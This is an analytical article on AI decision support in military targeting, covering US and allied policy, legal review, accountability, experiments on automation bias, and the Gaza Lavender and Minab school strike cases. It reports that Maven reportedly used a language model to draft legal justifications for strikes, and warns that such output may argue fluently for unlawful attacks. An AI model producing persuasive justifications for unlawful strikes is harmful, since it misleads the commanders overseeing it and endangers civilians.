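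*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum promises AI that is reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders "responsible and accountable". That phrase appears in a paragraph about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it refers only to obligations on those subjects. Commanders remain answerable for civilian harm under the law of armed conflict and military law.

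The end of the memorandum's next section matters more to targeting staffs, because it rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum in October 2024 had forbidden agencies to use AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The White House has ordered new governance policies, testing methods and an annex that will be classified, so an equivalent rule may exist or may be on its way, but none is now public.

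Suppliers had also limited how their models could be used. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither term would have stopped a commander's staff from using a model to compare options for a strike that the commander then approved. The dispute still matters for decision support because it means limits on such uses will have to come from law and the Pentagon's own policy.

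### What Congress has done

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

The act's most specific rule in this area concerns waivers of Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and give its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This is useful oversight of autonomous weapons, but a program outside the directive needs no waiver, so Congress would not be notified about it. The Institute for Law & AI also points to a framework in the act for assessing and overseeing AI models, which could help people judge whether a model is good enough to use. None of the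 provisions these two sources describe settles who must judge a strike or how.

The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced on 17 March 2026, would go further on a few points. It would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI to spy on Americans and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines "regardless of the merits" of machine decision-making, so better test results wouldn't change that conclusion.

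The bill has not become law. According to the legislative tracker Modern Action, its latest step was referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it would let the Defense Secretary grant short waivers of the rule on lethal force. Even if the bill passed, it would change little in the depot case, because a commander who approves the program's first option after ten seconds has given human authorisation.

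NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected the committee to include her proposal in the NDAA for 2027. The text that the committee approved on 10 June is closer to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed than to her proposal. It would still ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement.

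For decision support, the less dramatic provisions matter more. Liang lists requirements for systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, give their human controllers adequate monitoring data, and let people intervene. The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses. The version of the Coons bill published by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) would require the Pentagon to sort AI capabilities, as well as autonomous weapons, by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. If the final law kept that wording, it could apply to software that does not fire weapons.

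There are two reasons for caution. First, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts to them, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Second, the bill may fail. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), as of 17 November the House had passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, the Senate had failed in July to get enough votes to begin debate, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. As Liang describes it, the House version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, all these bills expire. Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee after that, so the proposal's ideas would probably return.

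### NATO and other allies

Most NATO members have ratified Additional Protocol I, so Articles 51 and 57 bind them as treaty law. Some also stated how they interpret the Protocol. Britain declared that commanders have to base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time, which is close to the reasonable-commander standard.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains principles for all military uses of AI, including decision support. The principles are political commitments to clear human responsibility, to applications that people can understand and trace, and to the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify how many options a staff should show or how long an officer must look at them. NATO's targeting doctrine is more concrete about the commander's own duty to judge whether harm would be excessive.

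The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI go further than American policy in one respect, because they apply across defence whether or not the AI is in a weapon. This avoids the American difficulty over what counts as a weapon system. Named senior officers are responsible for the AI's use, so how well the rules work depends on what those officers do before they sign off on it.

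A proposal from Brazil shows how software might implement a rule about human approval. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, would give AI agents different permissions at different levels of command. Agents that handle administrative data get the most freedom. Agents at the operational level may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve, and those at the tactical level may only give alerts and suggestions. Any recommendation that would affect a weapon must pass through a "human-approval gate".

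The design is untested. Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override the agents and how long they take to approve a recommendation. Both measures would be useful, because people who approve every recommendation within two seconds aren't exercising much control. But the approval step comes at the end of the process. If an agent had already dropped a smaller weapon from the list, nothing would prompt the person approving the recommendation to ask about it.

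### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Decision-support software doesn't clearly fit these words. It injures nobody directly, and a rule that required legal review of it might also cover every map and spreadsheet in a headquarters, which few people would want. But "method of warfare" refers to how a force fights, and a program that determines which options a commander sees may change that more than a new type of bomb does. This argument is stronger for software that ranks or discards options than for software that stores information.

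US practice may be moving towards a sharper division between weapons and other systems in legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 instruction on defences against drones. Under it, lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review. The instruction applies only to counter-drone systems, where the targets are mostly machines and delay can kill the people under attack. If the Pentagon applied the same division to targeting, software that shapes hundreds of strikes could get less legal scrutiny than a new warhead.

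Traditional weapon reviews would also need to change. Lawyers can examine a warhead once, because its design stays the same for years and tests can establish how it normally behaves. A model may get monthly updates, and its errors depend on the place, the data and how staff use it. The ICRC adds that machine learning can fail in ways that nobody could anticipate in testing. A useful review would therefore approve a particular version for a particular task under stated conditions, such as detecting vehicles in daylight on open ground, and the approval would lapse when any of these changed. Such reviews take time and need lawyers who understand the tests, which may be why few states seem eager to accept that Article 36 applies.

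### Who answers for an error spread across stages?

Suppose a strike on the depot would cause 9 civilian casualties, and the commander will accept no option above 5. Five people contribute to the estimate, and each understates the danger by 15 per cent. One uses a slightly old population figure, for example, and another measures the building a little short. The estimate becomes 9 × 0.85⁵, or about 4, so the option passes. Investigators who look at any one of the five will find a small, ordinary mistake.

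Under the Protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. This applies even if no one has identified the guilty individual, and the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier's program.

Individual criminal responsibility is much harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who believed an estimate of 4 didn't know that. Superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this rule is also hard to apply, because a program can't commit a crime and the small mistakes the five people made weren't crimes. The ICRC insists that responsibility stays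 with individuals and their commanders, but acknowledges that the way these systems work may make it difficult to enforce.

This problem is older than AI. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, after people in several places had misread what they saw. The Air Force's inspector general found that people had made errors in carrying out the strike, communicated poorly and tended to see what they expected, but had not broken the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, saying that the process had broken down and no individual had been negligent. AI could make such outcomes more common by adding contributors further from the strike, such as the engineer who chose the training pictures and the official who accepted the test results.

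One response is to make someone responsible for each connection between stages as well as for each stage. For example, the analyst is responsible for the harm estimate, and a named officer is responsible for confirming that it belongs to the option on the commander's screen. Such failures can be punished under military discipline even if they aren't war crimes. But it would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for an output that nobody could have checked in the time allowed. In that case, the person to question is whoever set the pace or accepted the system for use at that pace.

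Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, how old its data were, what it displayed, which options it removed and how long each person spent on the decision. The Senate bill's requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection would supply part of this. As Liang describes it, that requirement concerns the choice of targets. The record would also have to cover the choice of weapon, because the mistake that killed people across the road from the depot may have come after everyone had correctly identified the depot.

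## Do commanders weigh the options or accept what the machine offers?

A commander can formally approve an option without comparing it with any other. This can happen because of automation bias, anchoring, a short list that hides alternatives, or a lack of time.

### How a choice loses its substance

Automation bias can lead to *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A commander might approve a noon strike on the depot because the program recommends it, even though a photograph on the next screen shows a queue outside the bus company's shed. The crew might stop watching the road because no alert has appeared. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They happened partly because the automated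 tracking and identification functions of Patriot air-defence missiles failed. The established practice was to default to the automated settings.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment reported by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median guess was 25 percent for those who saw 10 and 45 percent for those who saw 65.

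A casualty estimate on a screen is much more persuasive than a number from a wheel. Suppose the program shows 4 expected casualties for a noon strike, and an officer knows that relatives from a bombed village have doubled the number of people in the apartments. The estimate should rise to 8, but an officer who adjusts upwards from 4 may stop at 5, which is still within a limit of 5.

A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes the problem of the short list, which keeps some options from the commander, from automation bias. In automation bias, the commander sees several options but gives the recommended one too much weight. If the short list for the depot omits the smaller weapon, a commander could study the list carefully and still not learn that the weapon was available.

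The commentary in War on the Rocks puts more blame on institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty than on software. That is partly right, but somebody also decided how many options the screen would show and how the program would rank them. A commander can't correct those decisions just by being more conscientious.

### Minutes per target

The effect of a growing workload on a fixed staff is easy to calculate:

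**Minutes per recommendation = (reviewers × hours each spends reviewing × 60) ÷ number of recommendations**

Suppose a headquarters has six reviewers, each with five hours left for reviewing after briefings, meals and other duties. Together they have 1,800 minutes per shift.

| Recommendations per shift | Time for each | Time per option, with four options each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 minutes | About 11 minutes |
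| 120 | 15 minutes | Just under 4 minutes |
| 600 | 3 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 3,600 | 30 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

If two people have to check each recommendation independently, all these times halve. Opening and reading the file also takes up some of the time. If that takes two minutes, a workload of 600 recommendations leaves one minute to think about each, and 900 leaves none. A staff that seems to be coping can therefore lose all its time for judgement when the workload rises by half.

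Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If 540 of the 600 targets are in open country and get one minute each, the other 60 can have 21 minutes each. This is sensible if the targets are sorted correctly. If the software has no record of the apartments, it will put the depot in the one-minute group.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Having enough time doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report two experiments, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants took as long as they liked to say which symbol it had carried.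 A robot then gave its assessment, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

The robot introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was in fact random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Disagreements after which participants reversed their decision about force | 61.9% | 66.7% |
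| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Many of those who deferred to it were still unsure. In the laboratory, participants who reversed their answers were no more confident afterwards than before.

The participants acted reasonably given what they believed about the robot. They never learned which answers were right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who expects to be right 60 per cent of the time, and the robot 90 per cent of the time, should expect to disagree with it in 42 per cent of rounds (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about five out of 12. Six disagreements would therefore be little evidence that the robot was unreliable. The participants'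 mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. A targeting staff could make the same mistake, since it may wait months to find out whether a recommendation was right.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that they didn't test people with relevant expertise.

### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

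In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The evidence is weaker for the most knowledgeable people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

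In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same exercise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 of them with the 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

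This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The adjustment for practice scores suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

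Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 cadet rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, which was about 524 (236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round used AI). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so there was nothing to change. Even without this problem, the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

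### Advice about whose lives to risk

Choosing between two strike options may have no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied such a choice in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then faced an invented war with five options, ranging from one that would kill all the soldiers and no civilians (6 million deaths) to one that would kill all the civilians and no soldiers (4 million deaths).

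The cadets recorded a choice before receiving any advice. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent. When the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

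The advice contained no new facts. One cadet wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness", but doubts like this didn't make the robot less influential overall. It is unclear how much the advice caused cadets to change their choices, because they all heard the two recommendations in the same order and no group had to choose again without advice. Some may have thought that a repeated question called for a new answer.

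### When military personnel trust the software less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study that most closely matches a real strike decision, found the opposite of automation bias. Published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, it used a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a program's advice, especially when expected collateral damage was high.

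Participants in a study were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations. These findings come from what appears to be the researchers' own account, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026).

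This is the best evidence that fears of blind obedience may be exaggerated, at least for this kind of system and this group of people. But comparing human and machine sources can't by itself show whether either approval rate was right. Participants may have trusted the intelligence officers too much, in which case their caution about the software was an improvement. They were also most reluctant where a mistaken approval would have harmed the most civilians.

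Surveys of American personnel also find caution. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members generally question the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) uses an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are closer to real commanders than cadets are, but the survey measured their trust in AI for strategic decisions. People who express doubts in a survey may still accept a recommendation when they are tired.

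| Study | What participants decided | How close this is to choosing a strike option |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Enemy or civilian, then fire or withdraw | Distant. The task tested memory for images and offered no choice of weapon |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Friendly or hostile aircraft | Distant. It resembles target identification more than weapon choice |
| Tossell and colleagues | How to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians | Partial. It had several options and a moral trade-off, but unrealistic numbers |
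| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Closest, though approving a strike differs from comparing weapons for it |

### People without software

Commanders who receive no machine advice can also choose badly. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, judges rated fewer than half of the plans people made without AI as viable. Tired officers overlook things, and a staff officer who opens a briefing with a favourite option can anchor the commander on it. In Tossell's study, human advisers swayed cadets about as much as the robot did.

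Rejecting a machine's good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

How often an officer should defer to a program depends on how accurate the program is. Suppose an officer identifies 70 per cent of vehicles correctly, a program identifies 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the program will be right in 27 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.9), and only the officer in 7 per cent (0.7 × 0.1), so when they disagree, the program is right about four times out of five. If the program were right only half the time, it would be right in 30 per cent of disagreements. The officer should usually defer to the first program and overrule the second, even though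 their screens may look identical.

As a program improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What might help

Showing uncertainty is a plausible remedy, and the West Point experiment offers some support. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. They paid attention to reliability, while the comparable civilians hardly did. But the experiment described the adviser's reliability only in general terms. It didn't test a range around a casualty estimate, such as "4, probably between 1 and 12", which is harder to interpret.

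In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion to the software, which is a benefit only if the software deserved more trust. A good explanation should lead officers to accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

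Showing rejected options is the most direct remedy for a short list, but none of the experiments described above tested it. In a simple test, two groups of officers would plan a strike on the same depot, and only one group would see the smaller weapon that the program had dropped because it would be two hours late. The researchers could count how many officers in each group asked for more time. They should also vary the number of rejected options, since showing forty might be no more useful than showing none.

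A staff could also have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before AI advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals rather than military operations.

In the aircraft experiments, Holbrook's experiments and Tossell's study, participants recorded an answer before seeing the advice, and many still changed it. Answering first therefore does not guarantee independent judgment. It may still help, but these experiments did not test whether it does, because none included a comparison group that saw the advice before answering. It also leaves a record of what the advice changed, so if an officer wrote "8 casualties" and then approved an estimate of 4, a reviewer can ask why.

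But an officer's first judgement may not stay independent for long. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports non-military experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its advice stopped. An officer who has used the same program for a year may write down the answer it would give, even without looking at the screen. It would be sensible for people who rarely use the program to make some of the estimates.

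The calculation above is stronger evidence for protecting review time than any of these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more obscured pictures. Comparing 7 seconds with 10 is also weak evidence about the difference between 3 minutes and 15. A headquarters could still set a minimum review time for targets near civilians and cap the number of recommendations to fit. With 1,800 minutes and a 15-minute minimum, it could review 120 such targets per shift. The rest would have to wait or go to another staff.

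The most encouraging military evidence is for training, but the West Point comparison can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person who becomes a cadet. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a very short course might do harm if it gave officers just enough knowledge to become overconfident. That is a guess, because their study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. A better study would randomly assign officers to different courses and test them on good and bad recommendations.

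Armed forces could track how often officers refuse recommendations. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that each unit appoint an officer to record system flaws and user mistakes. But a refusal rate is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether officers refused the right recommendations. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are bad and officers refuse 50. They may have caught every bad one, but if they refused at random, they probably caught only two or three and approved the other 47 or so.

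To tell whether commanders weigh the options or just accept them, somebody has to know which recommendations were bad. Airport security tests its screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many they notice. A military exercise could include strike options with planted errors, such as a midnight strike with a casualty estimate calculated for noon, and count how many the officers catch at different workloads. The planted errors should stay out of real operations, because an unnoticed one could lead to a real strike.

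## What happened when such systems were used in war?

Journalists, monitoring groups and military investigators have traced some errors in real wars to the staff work that came before them. The public knows most about three campaigns: Israel's war in Gaza, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, and US strikes in Somalia after 2017. Much of this information comes from anonymous officials.

### Gaza

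For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described several programs. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the resulting list and alerted officers when one of them entered his family's home. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the home.

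At one point Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample by hand, found about 10 per cent of it wrong, and approved the list for use without requiring anyone to examine the intelligence behind each name. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. Others said the main check was whether the target was a man, which would not identify men wrongly marked as fighters.

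The same officer said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so the number of targets can't fully explain such short reviews. He may have had other duties, but it also seems nobody expected him to do more.

Officers told Abraham that in the early weeks the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Drawing on its own interviews and on military records, the New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, and that the army began to tighten its rules in November. The figure of 20 is more credible because both investigations reached it, although both depend heavily on unnamed soldiers.

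These limits appear to have worked as advance permission, whereas the US casualty cut-off value formally only referred the decision to a higher authority. They also tied military advantage to the target's rank. But killing a junior fighter who is about to launch a rocket doesn't bring the same advantage as killing one of the same rank who is asleep and hasn't fought for a week.

The harm estimates may have been too low as well. The officers said the program reduced the number of people who had lived in a house before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with 10 residents counted as 5. But families often leave or stay together. If half of these 10-person houses are full and half are empty, the average is 5, but each house holds either 10 people or none.

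The tracking program could make this error worse. A man is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives, so the houses the army struck would tend to be full. If all of them were full, the true number of civilians would be twice the estimate, and a limit of 15 would in effect allow strikes on houses with 30. Watching each house first would have corrected this, but the officers said the army skipped that step to save time.

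The officers also said the army used unguided bombs against junior fighters because it didn't want to spend expensive guided ones on them. CNN reported in December 2023 that, according to a US intelligence assessment, 40 to 45 per cent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. An unguided bomb can be fairly accurate if the pilot releases it in a dive, and a US official told CNN that Israel was doing this. A real shortage of guided weapons might also limit which precautions are feasible, but a target's rank doesn't affect how many people live nearby. On the officers' account, people made this choice without a program recommending it.

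The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It told journalists that it doesn't use AI to identify fighters or predict whether someone is a fighter, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm of each strike and doesn't attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law.

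Both sides could be partly right, because an army's written rules can require an independent examination while an officer spends 20 seconds on it. They also disagree partly about what counts as identifying someone, since a database that ranks people by likelihood does much of the identifying before an analyst opens a file. Without the army's records, though, outsiders can't establish whether Lavender ranked people.

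Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate fighters from civilians, had counted nearly 15,000 deaths by the truce of late November 2023. It isn't publicly known how many of those people died in strikes that began with Lavender's list.

### Iran

US officials have advertised the role of software in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In a statement on 11 March, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reproduce, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Both claims can be true, but they don't establish how well anyone checked the targets, because a person can make every final decision and still have no realistic chance of finding a mistake.

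According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven system classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages, and uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Software would therefore be involved in phases two to four of the targeting cycle. The drafted justifications need particular care, because a program asked to justify a strike may produce a fluent argument for an unlawful one.

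Military Times also relays a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to review each one, because many people work at once and staffs can prepare fixed targets long before a war starts. For example, 20 reviewers working five hours a day could spend 6 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one day, or 42 minutes on each over a week. The actual number of reviewers and the time they had are not public.

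Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, reports that staffs in earlier conflicts could take hours to prepare target lists and assess whether each target suited the operation's objectives, but that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration initially suggested that Iranian forces were responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk,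 which Iran does not have.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many news outlets have repeated Bloomberg's story, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. The table combines details from Zee News, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

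| Point in the process | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Intelligence on the site | The main database still listed a military facility, although images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years |
| Correcting the record | An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the targeting database |
| Checking the target list | Staff had little time, and some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence |
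| Reviewing the danger to civilians | No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, after cuts to those teams |

On this account, the error began in target development, before anyone matched a weapon to the site, and later checks missed it. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. If he is right, a better choice of weapon would not have saved the school, because the staff was aiming at it.

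A collateral damage estimate might not have saved the building either, because it was listed as a military facility and the analyst would have had no reason to count children there. A recent image might have led the analyst to ask about the playground, which is a good reason to keep the rule that analysts must warn the commander when their images are old.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied Maven with old data. Officials cited by Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. Both explanations can be true, since some people failed to update the database and others assumed that the software would detect the error. The New Indian Express rightly notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Nor does the reporting establish that Maven generated the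 school's coordinates, which CNN's sources said Central Command had created from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

People make an error of omission if they expect Maven to give a warning and carry on when it gives none. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of a program's recommendations, but sceptics like them may still not think to question a missing warning.

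Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software had caused the error, according to Zee News. The company also said it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. That may fairly describe what it had agreed to supply. If so, some staff at Central Command badly misunderstood the tool, and somebody should have told them what it didn't check.

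After the strike, Palantir added a feature that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. That is promising, but nobody can judge how useful it is without knowing how many false alarms it raises and how many errors it misses. It also might not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless it had access to the separate system where the note was stored.

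A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, in Minab and the city of Lamerd. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report isn't binding but could support later efforts to hold people accountable. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

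The Pentagon had still not released its own report by mid-October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had earlier relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. According to The Straits Times, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was ongoing. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

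### Can people check targets at this pace?

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she doubted someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time.

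Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that when AI shortens the process, it becomes difficult to determine afterwards whether a person exercised meaningful judgement before the strike. Cooper's assurance about final decisions is hard to test for the same reason. A record that an officer pressed "approve" would confirm it, even if the officer had looked at nothing else.

The Minab case suggests that people checking a target need a source that doesn't repeat the original error, as well as enough time. An officer who spent an extra hour rechecking the same database would have found the same wrong entry. But the school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times, so someone who looked outside the database might have found the school in minutes.

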